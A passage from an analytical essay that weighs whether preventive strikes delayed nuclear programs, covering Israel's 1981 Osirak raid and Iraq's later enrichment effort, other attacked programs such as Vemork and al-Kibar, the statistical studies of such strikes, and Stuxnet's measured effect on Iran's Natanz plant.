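| Reactor fuel under safeguards | no uranium extracted | one device by the end of February 1991 |
| Weapon design | several parts unfinished | first weapon by the summer of 1991 |

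The separators worked badly. In their best month, the eight at Al Tarmiya made about 5% of what they should have, at a much lower enrichment than planned. From 1988 to the end of 1990, the whole electromagnetic program produced about 1.3 kg of mostly low-enriched uranium, containing roughly 73 grams of uranium-235. Albright assumes that one bomb takes 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which contains about 200 times as much uranium-235.

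In 1990 Jafar expected the 1,000 centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for a bomb. Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge work, later told Albright that 1997 or 1998 was more likely. Albright gives less weight to Obeidi's pessimism because Iraq had already bought so much equipment and expertise. He estimates that Iraq would have had enough uranium for its first bomb by 1995 and for a second in 1996. However, his yearly totals reach two bombs' worth in 1995, which is the date Reiter reports. From 1997 Iraq could have made about 55 kg a year, enough for three bombs.

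Iraq had also not finished designing the weapon. It still had to complete the shaped explosives and the neutron source, and to learn how to turn enriched uranium into bomb parts. It had just begun looking for a test site. But the Iraqis told inspectors that this work was only about a year behind the schedule set in 1988, so enriched uranium might still have been the bottleneck.

### How much the program grew

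The most quoted evidence that the raid backfired is the program's growth. Reiter writes that after 1981 it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. In a footnote, he cites Hamza's 2003 appearance on CNN's *Crossfire* and Jafar's memoir, but doesn't say which numbers came from which source. Hamza often exaggerated, so the figures need other support.

Some evidence supports the headcount. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who put the weapons program at 5,000 people. A total of several thousand seems reasonable, though Albright thought only a few hundred were key personnel. The starting figure of 400 is harder to confirm, and it may count only scientists while the later totals include technicians.

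The $10 billion figure looks doubtful. Albright estimates that Iraq's enrichment work cost more than $1 billion and says it was far larger than the effort to design the weapon. Unless his estimate is much too low, the other $9 billion is hard to explain.

Much of the effort Iraq added after the raid was wasted. Iraq spent years on diffusion before giving it up, and it nearly finished the buildings at Ash Sharqat but never installed a separator there. Braut-Hegghammer describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. She writes that Saddam became more determined after the raid but that the program made little progress.

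### What else could explain the growth

Captured Iraqi records show that, years before the raid, Saddam wanted a bomb to counter Israel's. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), he told military officials in June 1978 that if Arab armies massed for war, Israel would threaten them with an atomic bomb, and they would have to stop unless they had one too. At a meeting of senior officials on 27 March 1979, he proposed asking "our Soviet friends" for a single weapon. He thought that once Israel's bomb was neutralized, the Arabs could fight a long conventional war to win back the land they had lost in 1967.

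In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Brands and Palkki (2011) conclude that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes. If they are right, the raid did not create his desire for a bomb, and he would probably have kept wanting one if Israel had not attacked the reactor.

But these records show what Saddam wanted, not what he ordered his scientists to do. In 1979 he hoped to get a bomb from Moscow, which suggests that he did not expect one from his own laboratories soon. The evidence that the raid triggered the program is still mainly what Iraqis said afterward. Jafar told inspectors that the raid was a good catalyst for the enrichment program and that Iraq could not have carried out the program without the attack. He had reason to blame Israel, but the program did begin within months of the raid, which supports his account.

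Iraq's war with Iran, which began in September 1980, is another possible cause. In 1981 Saddam said that Iraq needed protection against scientific advances in Iran and Israel, and Reiter says the Iranian revolution had already increased Iraq's interest in a bomb. But the war also drained the treasury, and Ramberg's article for the Arms Control Association lists the war among the reasons the nuclear program was in poor shape before the raid.

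Iraq could afford the program because of its oil revenue. According to The Washington Times, Bhatia and McGrory think Saddam's vast investment of that revenue might have succeeded if he had not invaded Kuwait. Any large secret program would have needed this money, whatever prompted it.

The raid explains why Iraq started its enrichment program better than it explains how large the program later became. Iraq signed the contract for Al Tarmiya and began work on centrifuges in 1987, six years after the raid, then decided to build weapons and found its German suppliers in 1988. The missed deadline, Kamal's takeover and the foreign help explain the expansion more directly. The raid influenced it less directly, since without the 1981 decision there might have been no program to expand.

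### Testing the four verdicts

If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, Iraq would probably have had its first bomb in about 1995. Braut-Hegghammer and Albright both put it in the mid-1990s. Readers can use this date to check a claim about how long the raid delayed the bomb. Subtracting the claimed delay from 1995 gives the year in which Iraq would, on that claim, have had a bomb without the raid.

| Claimed delay | Year of the first bomb without the raid |
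|---|---|
| Barak: as many as 15 years | 1980 |
| Israel: at least a decade | 1985 or earlier |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute: several years | around 1990 |
| Reiter: no substantial delay, perhaps acceleration | about 1995 or later |

By this measure Barak's upper figure is impossible, because the reactor was not due to start until 1981, though he may have been counting differently. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, reports the Israeli claim of a decade. That claim is consistent with Begin's forecast that Iraq would have bombs within about four years, but it assumes Iraq would have used Osirak successfully while the French and the IAEA were watching. The Foreign Policy Research Institute bases its more cautious estimate on reports that around 1980 Iraq was within a few years of a simple device.

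Tamsett's argument does not depend on the reactor having worked that well, because he argues that without the raid, Iraq could have spent its money on secret plutonium reactors instead of enrichment. Reiter replies that Iraq began Project 182 only because it had lost Osirak, and that the new reactor might have been impossible without Osirak's parts. The shortage of heavy water also counts against Tamsett. So do the five grams of plutonium, since a secret reactor would have been useless without a much larger plant to reprocess its fuel.

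Tamsett also says the raid drew attention to Iraq and made sensitive equipment harder to buy. Yet during the 1980s Iraq bought a Japanese high-speed camera, a German flash X-ray machine and, most importantly, centrifuge technology. Reiter's response is weaker on Tamsett's claim that splitting the work among hidden sites slowed it down. He objects that Tamsett gives no examples, but Ash Sharqat appears to be one. Iraq built it in case of another raid, then found it could not train enough people for two plants and postponed the second.

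Reiter's best argument for acceleration is that the raid made Iraq start its secret program earlier. He expects that without the raid, Iraq would have tried to use Osirak, run into the inspectors, and only then begun a secret program. The real program would have taken about 14 years, from Saddam's order in 1981 to a likely bomb in 1995. If Saddam had waited until 1985, the same 14 years would have ended in 1999, so the raid would have brought the bomb forward by four years. But a later program might have moved faster, since Iraq would have found its German suppliers sooner after starting. If Saddam would have given the order in 1981 anyway, perhaps because of the war with Iran, the raid made little difference.

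Reiter's argument is weaker when he says that design problems would have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991 whether or not Israel attacked. Iraq timed its decision to build weapons around when it expected to have enriched uranium. If Osirak had produced plutonium in the mid-1980s, Iraq would have had reason to begin serious weapon design earlier. It would still have needed several years and more staff than it had in 1981, so Reiter may be right, but the state of the design in 1991 doesn't prove it.

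Betts finds no evidence of delay and says Iraq was very close to a bomb nine years after the raid. He suggests that Saddam might have had one if he had waited another year to invade Kuwait. That would have been possible only if Iraq had used its reactor fuel, because Jafar estimated that Iraq's own enriched uranium was at least three years away. Iraq denied that, before the invasion, it had considered diverting the fuel. Albright reports strong suspicions that Iraq had planned to do so all along, but no documents to support them.

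In her 2011 article, Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid triggered Iraq's covert program but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, quote her conclusion that the program's transformation and intensification mattered most. She is also more specific than Reiter about Osirak's purpose. According to her Belfer Center brief, Iraq wanted the reactor to develop know-how for a later, better plutonium reactor outside safeguards. If so, Israel destroyed a training facility for a plan that might have taken until well into the 1990s.

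In 2011 she wrote that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted its program. Kamal told Saddam in the fall of 1990 that Iraq had reached the threshold, but in her more cautious 2016 article she writes that this wasn't true. The separators' poor output supports the later account.

Her verdict seems to me the best supported of the four, because it accounts for both the slow progress and the change in Iraq's plans. But it depends on the assumption that Saddam would not have launched a secret program for some years if Israel had left Osirak alone. His statements of 1978 and 1979 make that less certain than the scientists suggest.

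### Whether a short delay was enough

Pollack's defense of the raid requires only that it delayed Iraq's weapons program long enough to leave Saddam without a bomb in 1991. He says the raid also kept Iraq from having one during its war with Iran, which ended in 1988.

The raid deserves credit for Iraq's lack of a bomb in the Gulf War only if Iraq would otherwise have been on course to build one before 1991. The Israeli estimates meet this condition, but Reiter's does not. If Reiter is right, Iraq would have had no bomb when the war began, even without the raid.

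Even if the raid did delay Iraq's program, the delay mattered only because Saddam later invaded Kuwait, a decision unrelated to the raid. Ramberg writes in an article for the Arms Control Association that the invasion saved Israel from having to destroy the enrichment program. Without the invasion, Iraq would probably have had a bomb a few years later.

This doesn't refute Eisenstadt's argument for delay. Suppose that each year carries a 5% chance of a war, a coup or some other event that ends the program. A one-year delay then gives a 5% chance of stopping the bomb for good, a five-year delay about 23%, and a ten-year delay about 40%. Pollack can argue that the raid gave Israel several more years in which such an event could happen, and that one did when Iraq invaded Kuwait. But a raid that speeds up the program leaves less time for such an event. If Reiter is right that the raid accelerated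 Iraq's program, the invasion of Kuwait saved Israel from a danger that the raid had increased.

The invasion also nearly led Iraq to a bomb sooner, because it prompted the crash effort. Inspectors roughly estimated that Iraq could have been five to eleven months from a crude device when the bombing began.

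## Other attacked programs and the statistical comparisons

The argument over Osirak depends on what Saddam would have done if Israel had not attacked the reactor, which is hard to establish. Comparing several attacked programs partly addresses this problem, because it might show whether strikes usually delay or hasten a bomb even though historians dispute each case.

### Sixteen attacks on four programs

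In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear programs and found modest delays after peacetime strikes and less success in wartime. Wartime attackers often missed, either because the operation went wrong or because they did not know where the critical sites were. Kreps and Fuhrmann thought that many of the conditions behind past successes were absent in Iran.

The sixteen attacks provide fewer than sixteen independent tests of whether raids work, because attackers repeatedly struck the same places. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* names only four countries whose programs other states attacked before those countries had a bomb: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria.

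There is even less evidence from peacetime. Fuhrmann's survey includes four attacks outside a full-scale war: Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq, American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993, American and British strikes on Iraq in 1998, and Israel's raid on Syria. Fuhrmann says the 1993 strikes significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment. But the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe leave the 1993 and 1998 strikes out of their data because the facilities were already inactive and under inspectors' seal, and the attackers meant to punish Iraq. Strikes on sealed equipment can't have delayed the program much, so the peacetime finding rests mainly on Israel's two raids.

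If strikes had no effect and each target had a 50% chance of falling behind schedule for other reasons, both Israeli raids would still look successful one time in four. The two cases are also too similar to show which conditions matter. Each time, Israel hit a single foreign-supplied reactor that had not started operating, in a country far from a bomb. Any of these features could explain the result, and no statistical method can separate their effects without cases that have some of the features but not others.

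### Vemork, 1942–44

Germany needed heavy water for its planned reactors, and its only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. British commandos tried to reach the plant in 1942 and failed. Norwegian resistance fighters then sabotaged it with Allied support, and in November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it. Fuhrmann estimates that the bombing set production back by a few months. In 1944 Germany tried to ship its heavy water and related equipment out of Norway, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them across a lake.

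No single attack appears to have delayed Germany by more than months, though together they persuaded it to move its stock of heavy water. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, argues that scientific and other errors would probably have kept Germany from coming close to a bomb before it lost the war. If so, the attacks delayed the supply of heavy water but not a weapon. The Allies could not have known this, so Reiter's argument is much more relevant to what the attacks achieved than to whether the Allies were right to make them.

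### Bushehr in the 1980s

Iraq first raided Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Bushehr on 24 March 1984. David Rodman, writing on a Times of Israel blog, counts six or seven raids through 1987, each by a small number of aircraft. One of them, in November 1987, killed a West German nuclear official.

Iraq may not have been trying to stop Iran from building a bomb. Fuhrmann describes the raids as part of a broader campaign against Iran's economy and industry, and Rodman thinks it is unclear whether Iraq was aiming at the nuclear program or just saw a promising target. An IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear installations, which Iran had supported, did not stop Iraq. Iran resumed building the plant after the war.

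Bushehr was still not running two decades after the first raid, but Rodman notes that Iran had abandoned construction before Iraq attacked, so the raids interrupted no work. After the war, Germany declined to revive the project and Russia took it over, promising to finish the first unit by 1999. A Washington Institute study, written while the unit was still incomplete, attributed the repeated delays to technical and financial problems. The damage presumably made the plant more expensive to finish, but nobody has shown how much time it added.

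Even a long delay at Bushehr would be little evidence that the attacks delayed an Iranian bomb. Iran later came within reach of a weapon by enriching uranium in centrifuges, which did not require the power plant.

### The 1991 air war on Iraq

In 1991 the United States and its allies attacked Iraq's weapons program, which had already spread across many sites. Reiter counts nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. He says they generally hit their assigned targets, while Fuhrmann says many of the bombs aimed at nuclear sites missed. Both say the attackers did not know about some of the facilities, which was the larger problem. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that the air campaign "hit only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets".

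The bombing interrupted Iraq's crash effort to make a weapon from its reactor fuel but did not eliminate the larger enrichment program. In *No Military Options*, an opinion article against attacking Iran, Cirincione (2006) writes that 43 days of bombing failed to destroy Iraq's program and that it ended only when UN teams destroyed the equipment on the ground.

Iraq never resumed the program. Reiter, who is skeptical of strikes in general, says that Saddam ended it after 1991. But Saddam had also lost a war, and inspectors now had access to his factories. They could search buildings that pilots had not known to bomb, and return to check them. The air war was partly responsible for the outcome, because the bombing contributed to the defeat that let the inspectors in. Without the inspections, though, the same raids would have left Iraq with much of what it needed to continue.

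### Al-Kibar, 2007

Syria built its reactor at al-Kibar in secret, with North Korean help. According to former US president George W. Bush's memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, Israel's prime minister Ehud Olmert asked him to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, before it began operating. Few governments condemned the raid.

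Syria responded by bulldozing the site, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more about it. Inspectors who visited in 2008 nevertheless found traces of uranium, and the agency reported that the building had resembled a reactor. In 2009 it found uranium at a second Syrian site. In 2011 it concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

Al-Kibar is the most favorable case for preventive strikes because there is no public evidence that Syria tried to rebuild the reactor. The civil war that began in 2011 makes it hard to say how strongly the case supports them. Eisenstadt estimates that replacing a plutonium reactor takes at least five to seven years, so even if Syria had started rebuilding the day after the raid, it would still have been building when the war broke out three and a half years later. The war would also have disrupted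 the original reactor, had it survived, because the government lost control of large areas of eastern Syria, where the reactor was located, for years.

The raid's effect before 2011 is clearer. Without it, Syria would probably have had a working reactor during some of those years. Whether it would also have had a bomb depends on how soon it could have extracted the plutonium and made a weapon, and whether it could have done both without being caught. Syria left the site empty from 2007 to 2011, before the war could have kept it from rebuilding. It may have given up, feared another raid, lost its North Korean supplier or not had time to start again.

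### States choose whom to attack

Fuhrmann's survey also covers programs that other states seriously considered attacking but left alone. Comparing these with the attacked programs appears to provide strong evidence that strikes work.

| Program | What its enemies did | Bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Allies attacked, 1942–44 | No |
| Iraq | Iran, Israel, the US and Britain attacked, 1980–98 | No |
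| Iran | Iraq attacked, 1984–87 | None known |
| Syria | Israel attacked, 2007 | No |
| China | US considered attacking, early 1960s | Yes |
| Israel | Egypt planned an attack, 1967 | Yes |
| South Africa | Soviet Union considered attacking, 1970s | Yes, later dismantled |
| Pakistan | India considered attacking, 1982–87 | Yes |
| North Korea | US considered attacking, 1994 | Yes |

None of the four attacked programs is known to have produced a bomb, while all five of the others did. If the four targets had been picked at random from these nine programs, the chance of picking exactly the four without a known bomb would have been 1 in 126, which is striking even in a small sample.

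Governments decided whether to attack by weighing the danger of a rival's bomb against the damage a war might do and the chance that an attack would succeed. Those same considerations affect whether the rival gets a bomb. The United States did not attack China or North Korea partly because it expected a war to be too destructive. A country strong enough to make a war that destructive may also have the engineers, money and allies to finish a weapon. Germany and Iraq were in wars that they lost, and their defeat both exposed them to attack and prevented them from getting a bomb.

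The table also leaves out some programs. Bas and Coe tentatively add Libya in 2003 to the programs that the United States seriously considered attacking, and Libya gave up its program that year without being bombed. The table omits India because India had tested a device a decade before Pakistan considered attacking it in 1984.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) examines what leads states to attack nuclear programs. It covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

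This is hard to reconcile with the individual cases. In the 1980s, Indian officials held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because they expected the world to condemn them. Such worries may be common both among governments that attack and among those that don't. If so, they would not predict an attack even if they occasionally prevented one. The study also groups considering an attack with carrying one out, but fear of the consequences may matter most at the final step.

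### Attacks when a bomb seems close

States also choose when to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can only partly observe a rival's program. Because war is destructive, the state waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent.

The paper compares this prediction with past intelligence estimates. According to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the paper, the data contain 219 cases. In peacetime, a preventive attack occurred in about 6% of the cases where estimates put the bomb less than four years away, and in 1.9% of the others. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the bomb seemed close. Fear of an imminent bomb thus seems to lead governments to discuss an attack much more reliably than it leads them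 to carry one out.

The size of each group is unclear because the summary first describes all 219 cases as close to a bomb and then divides them into close and distant ones. A case is probably one program in one year, since a related test in the paper's appendix covers just 22 program episodes. If 219 is the total, the percentages are based on at most about 13 attacks, and moving one attack between the groups would change them noticeably.

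Bas and Coe mostly had to use American estimates of when each program would succeed. For Iraq before 1981 and Syria before 2007, they assumed that no potential attacker expected a bomb soon, because neither country had finished a suitable reactor. But Cirincione says Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, acted on a worst-case estimate that Iraq was one to two years from a bomb. If an attack depends on what the attacker believes, Osirak belongs among the cases where the attacker thought a bomb might be close, which would strengthen Bas and Coe's argument about timing.

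American estimates were also often wrong. Reiter recalls that in July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA did not expect a Soviet bomb until mid-1951. The day before China's first test in 1964, the agency expected the test to be six to eight months away.

If attackers wait until a bomb seems close, comparing attacked programs with others makes strikes look less effective at delaying programs than they are. For example, suppose an attacked program had three years left and the strike added three more, while the average program that was not attacked had ten years left. The attacked state would get its bomb in six years, and the others in ten on average. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that strikes speed programs up, even though the strike doubled the attacked program's remaining time.

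The choice of vulnerable targets biases the comparison the other way. Attackers are more likely to strike a program that depends on a single reactor they can find and destroy than one spread across dozens of hidden workshops. According to Reiter, as early as 1993 the US Air Force opposed striking North Korea because it might not know where important parts of the program were. Past strikes may therefore have achieved more than a strike on a dispersed program would. It's not clear which bias is larger.

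Bas and Coe's data also cannot show whether strikes delay programs, because the coding assumes that they do. Bas and Coe treat Iraq's program as a new one after the Osirak raid, and Iran's as a new one after the last successful strike on Bushehr, on the grounds that each had to restart from the first stage. That may be reasonable for studying who gets attacked and when, but any estimate from these data of how far a raid set a program back would reflect that assumption.

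### How a delay can make the attacker relax

In Bas and Coe's model, delaying a program can also make a bomb more likely, whether or not the target state is angry or determined. A slower program seems less urgent to stop, so the state monitoring it waits longer before attacking. That extra time can give the program more chances to succeed than the slowdown took away.

Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose a program has a 20% chance each year of completing its first stage and, after that, a 40% chance each year of finishing a bomb. The watching state has a 30% chance each year of discovering which stage the program has reached. It attacks if it discovers that the program is in the second stage, or if it has gone a full year without news. Sabotage then lowers the yearly chance of finishing from 40% to 30%.

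| Yearly chance of finishing a bomb | Years without news before an attack | Chance that the state gets a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 11% |
| 30%, after sabotage | 1 | 8% |
| 30%, after sabotage | 2 | 20% |

Sabotage lowers the chance of a bomb if the watching state stays equally alert, but nearly doubles it if that state waits a second year without news. The example assumes the extra year of patience, though in the full model the watching state usually does become more patient when the last stage gets harder.

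Better intelligence can have a similar effect. It makes an advanced program easier to detect, but it also produces more reports that a program is still at an early stage, and each of these gives the program more time. In Bas and Coe's model, the second effect outweighs the first only when monitoring is poor and the watching state is quick to attack.

The model assumes that the watching state knows how much harder a strike has made the work and adjusts its patience sensibly. Governments may overestimate what a strike achieved and relax more than the model implies. According to Cirincione, Israel was unaware of Iraq's new effort for most of the 1980s. Governments can also watch a damaged program more closely than before, which makes the delay worth more.

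### Does the stage of the program decide the outcome?

In a brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that strikes set back early programs the most and may speed up advanced ones. She also describes a middle group of states that are still moving toward the full process of making bomb material. A strike could slow or speed up their programs, because such a state has lost costly facilities and may fear another attack, but it also has a new reason to want a deterrent.

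Knowledge is one reason to expect early and advanced programs to respond differently to a strike. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, points out that scientists in weapons programs learn many things through experience that they cannot always pass on in written instructions. An advanced program has more people with this knowledge, and they usually survive the destruction of a building. An early program that loses its reactor also loses the place where its scientists would have gained that experience.

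The five main cases give the hypothesis a mixed record.

| Target | Position when attacked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vemork | Germany had no working reactor | Months of lost production, then an attempt to move the heavy water |
| Osirak | Reactor not yet running | A secret enrichment program |
| Bushehr | Unfinished power plant, construction stopped | Construction resumed after the war |
| Iraq, 1991 | Several secret projects, no bomb material of its own | Program ended under inspection |
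| Al-Kibar | Reactor not yet running | No known rebuilding |

Syria fits Braut-Hegghammer's argument best. Iraq was at a similar stage in 1981 but, unlike Syria, started a large secret program within months of the strike. Braut-Hegghammer allows for this by saying that the outcome also depends on the target's security environment. Iraq was at war with Iran, had oil money to spend and had a leader who had wanted a bomb for years. These differences may explain the contrast with Syria better than the state of the two countries' reactors.

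She could also place Iraq in the middle group, where her hypothesis permits either result. This would save the hypothesis but make it harder to test, since she gives no measure for assigning a program to a group before the outcome is known. The attacks on Vemork and Bushehr don't help much in testing it, because Germany was about to lose the war and Bushehr may not have been part of a weapons program when Iraq attacked it.

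Iraq's program in 1991 was the only advanced one attacked before 2025, and the result was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Iraq gave up the program even though it had thousands of experienced staff, many of its sites had survived, and its leader had just suffered a heavy attack. Knowledge and motive were evidently not enough to rebuild the program while inspectors were dismantling the equipment.

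But she was describing a government free to respond as it chose, so the 1991 case does not refute her. She also says that strikes may be counterproductive unless someone addresses the target's security concerns afterward. Before 2025 no state had bombed an advanced program and then left the target's government free to rebuild, so nobody had tested the part of her hypothesis that predicted acceleration.

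### Programs that never began

The largest benefit of preventive strikes may be that some governments never start a weapons program because they expect to be attacked. Counting the effects of past raids would miss these cases, since they don't appear in any list of attacked facilities.

In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro give a reason to think that this happens. They argue that a state builds a bomb only if it faces a serious threat without a reliable ally's support, and only if its own forces or an ally's protection can deter a preventive attack. A weak, unprotected state may badly want a bomb but be unable to get one, because a stronger enemy would strike first. The political scientist Robert Powell, in an endorsement of the book, says that weak states without a great power's protection have never developed nuclear weapons.

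The pattern is consistent with deterrence, but weak states also tend to lack money, engineers and suppliers. Showing that the threat of attack prevented a program requires evidence that the government wanted a bomb, could have pursued one, expected an attack and held back for that reason. A leader may drop the idea without leaving a record, or may explain the decision by citing a treaty or a principle rather than admit to fearing an attack.

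Research on economic sanctions faces the same difficulty. Reviewers discussing Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* on ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, note that leaders anticipate sanctions when deciding whether to seek a bomb. The states most afraid of sanctions never incur them, so a study of punished states includes only those willing to take the risk and makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Studies of strikes probably have the same problem, because a government that built a reactor despite the danger may also be unusually determined to replace it.

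Bas and Coe's model, however, does not support the idea that a threat of attack prevents programs from starting. Without a deal, the rival in the model invests whenever it can, partly because investing costs it nothing and success would greatly increase its bargaining power. Real programs are expensive, so a high enough chance of losing everything in a raid could still deter a government from starting one.

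A threat might also work through negotiation. In separate work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe argue that two sides can reach a deal only if costly conflict would otherwise follow. They expect deals either early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when a bomb seems near and the offer must be more generous. A government that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and keep building, so the threat that makes a deal possible may first encourage the program.

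Threats can also change a program's form. Reiter says that since 1981 some states have hardened their facilities, built duplicates and kept their locations secret. The public record is likely to contain more evidence of threats driving programs into hiding than of threats preventing them, because outsiders sometimes discover hidden facilities but can't discover a program that nobody started.

Deterrence clearly failed in at least one case, Syria. Bas and Coe date its nuclear program from 2001, twenty years after Israel bombed a reactor in neighboring Iraq. The program relied on a secret reactor and a supplier that was unlikely to disclose it.

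## Covert sabotage of Iran's program before 2025

Unlike the reactors that Israel bombed in Iraq and Syria, Iran's main enrichment plant was already running when saboteurs attacked it. IAEA inspectors were counting its centrifuges and weighing its uranium, so analysts can compare output before and after an attack.

### What Stuxnet did to output at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm that altered the speed of motors like those in Iran's centrifuges. Analysts generally believe the United States and Israel developed it. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, worked out from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its main enrichment plant, near the city of Natanz, in late 2009 or early 2010. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reports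 that the inspectors' cameras recorded workers hauling away many crates of broken equipment.

Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, breaks often. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that failures could reach 10% a year, or about 870 machines at Natanz. Losing 1,000 in six months or less was at least twice that rate. Albright's team called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation that left questions open. A bad batch of parts could also have caused the losses, and the team could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls Stuxnet was written to attack.

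The IAEA's counts show the effect on the plant. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) describes the plant's status in January 2010, just after the worst of the breakage, and the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010) reproduces the agency's report for November 2010.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | In groups that Iran was feeding with uranium | Source |
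|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2009 | 7,221 | 4,920 | IAEA |
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | IAEA |
| 29 January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | IAEA |
| 24 May 2010 | 8,528 | 3,936 | IAEA |
| 5 November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | UN Security Council |

The installed total hardly changed because it included machines that Iran had disconnected. Centrifuges work in linked groups called cascades, which had 164 machines each at that time. In January 2010, 11 of the 18 cascades in the worst-hit part of the plant had some machines disconnected.

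Yet the plant was producing enriched uranium faster than before. By November 2008 it had made 839 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes through the centrifuges. Inspectors verified totals of 1,808 kg in November 2009 and 3,135 kg in October 2010. Average output rose from about 80 kg a month between the first two dates to about 123 kg a month between the last two, when the breakage occurred. The later product was slightly less enriched, at 3.37% uranium-235 instead of 3.47%, but that explains only a little of the increase.

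Iran could raise output with fewer machines because it had been running them badly. Albright and colleagues note that even the higher rate was far below the centrifuges' design rate. They also suggest that operators may have quickly replaced broken machines in the cascades that were enriching, which would have hidden some of the damage.

### How long a delay that amounts to

US officials claimed that the worm set Iran back by 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. The number of operating centrifuges gives this claim some support. It fell after May 2009 and did not exceed its earlier level until between November 2010 and February 2011, when IAEA (2011) found Iran feeding uranium into 31 cascades, or at least 5,084 centrifuges if all the cascades were full. By that measure, Iran lost up to 21 months.

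But the amount of enriched uranium matters more for a bomb than the number of centrifuges running. In February 2011, Albright and his co-authors called Stuxnet's effect significant because it delayed the plant's expansion and used up a limited supply of replacement centrifuges. They also concluded, in the same analysis quoted by the newspaper Dawn, that Stuxnet did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium.

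Iran's stock of enriched uranium might still have grown faster without Stuxnet. How much faster depends on how many centrifuges Iran would have run. Between the stocktakings of November 2009 and October 2010, an average of about 4,000 were enriching uranium. At the same output per centrifuge, keeping the 4,920 from May 2009 running would have produced about 300 kg more in those eleven months, equal to two and a half months of actual output. Running all 8,692 installed centrifuges would have produced almost 1,600 kg more, equal to over a year's output.

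The larger figure is based on attributing every idle centrifuge to Stuxnet. Iran already had 2,301 installed machines idle in May 2009, before the worm is thought to have reached the plant. In November 2011, more than a year after outsiders had identified the worm, IAEA (2011) reported that Iran was feeding uranium into only 37 of 54 cascades. Iran evidently had other reasons for leaving machines idle, so a loss of a few months of output seems much more plausible than a year or more.

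Barzashka (2013) goes further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, arguing that the evidence of damage is circumstantial and inconclusive and that the attack may have left Iran better off. One of her reasons, which Physics Today summarizes in *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), is that the worm revealed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed. Another, which Datamation quotes, is that Iran came closer to being able to build a bomb while other countries believed the worm had held it back. In Bas and Coe's model, a delay creates this danger by making the watching state more patient.

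The figures support her claim that the effect was small better than her claim that Iran benefited. Output had already risen by January 2010, months before outsiders identified the worm, so repairs prompted by its discovery probably did not cause that first rise. Iran may have run the plant more securely afterward, but nobody has shown how much more uranium it produced as a result.

Her point about timing is stronger. Iran was not making weapons-grade uranium in 2009 or 2010. Firstpost quotes her as saying that if it had been, a cyberattack could have given other countries valuable time to stop it by other means. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* reports that in early 2011 the US estimated breakout time at about a year and thought Iran unlikely to use Natanz for a breakout in 2011 or 2012. A few months' lost output is therefore weak evidence of when Iran would have had a bomb. The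 timing also meant that the attackers revealed their method when there was no breakout to interrupt.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that building a cyberweapon able to damage a particular industrial plant is so complicated that it favors states with large resources. Even those states gain only a marginal advantage, and they can't be sure how the machinery, or the people running it, will respond. Many people had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Stuxnet, that cyberweapons let weak states hurt strong ones cheaply. The Cato Institute quotes Lindsay as saying that the worm at best "produced only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

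He has since argued that Stuxnet is better understood as part of two decades of covert campaigns than as a single act of cyberwar, according to the Hertie School. This makes the delay harder to judge, because many small losses could add up. Albright and colleagues, for instance, say that years of interference with Iran's illegal purchases abroad, including the sabotage of power units from Turkey, significantly slowed its centrifuge work.

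### The killing of scientists

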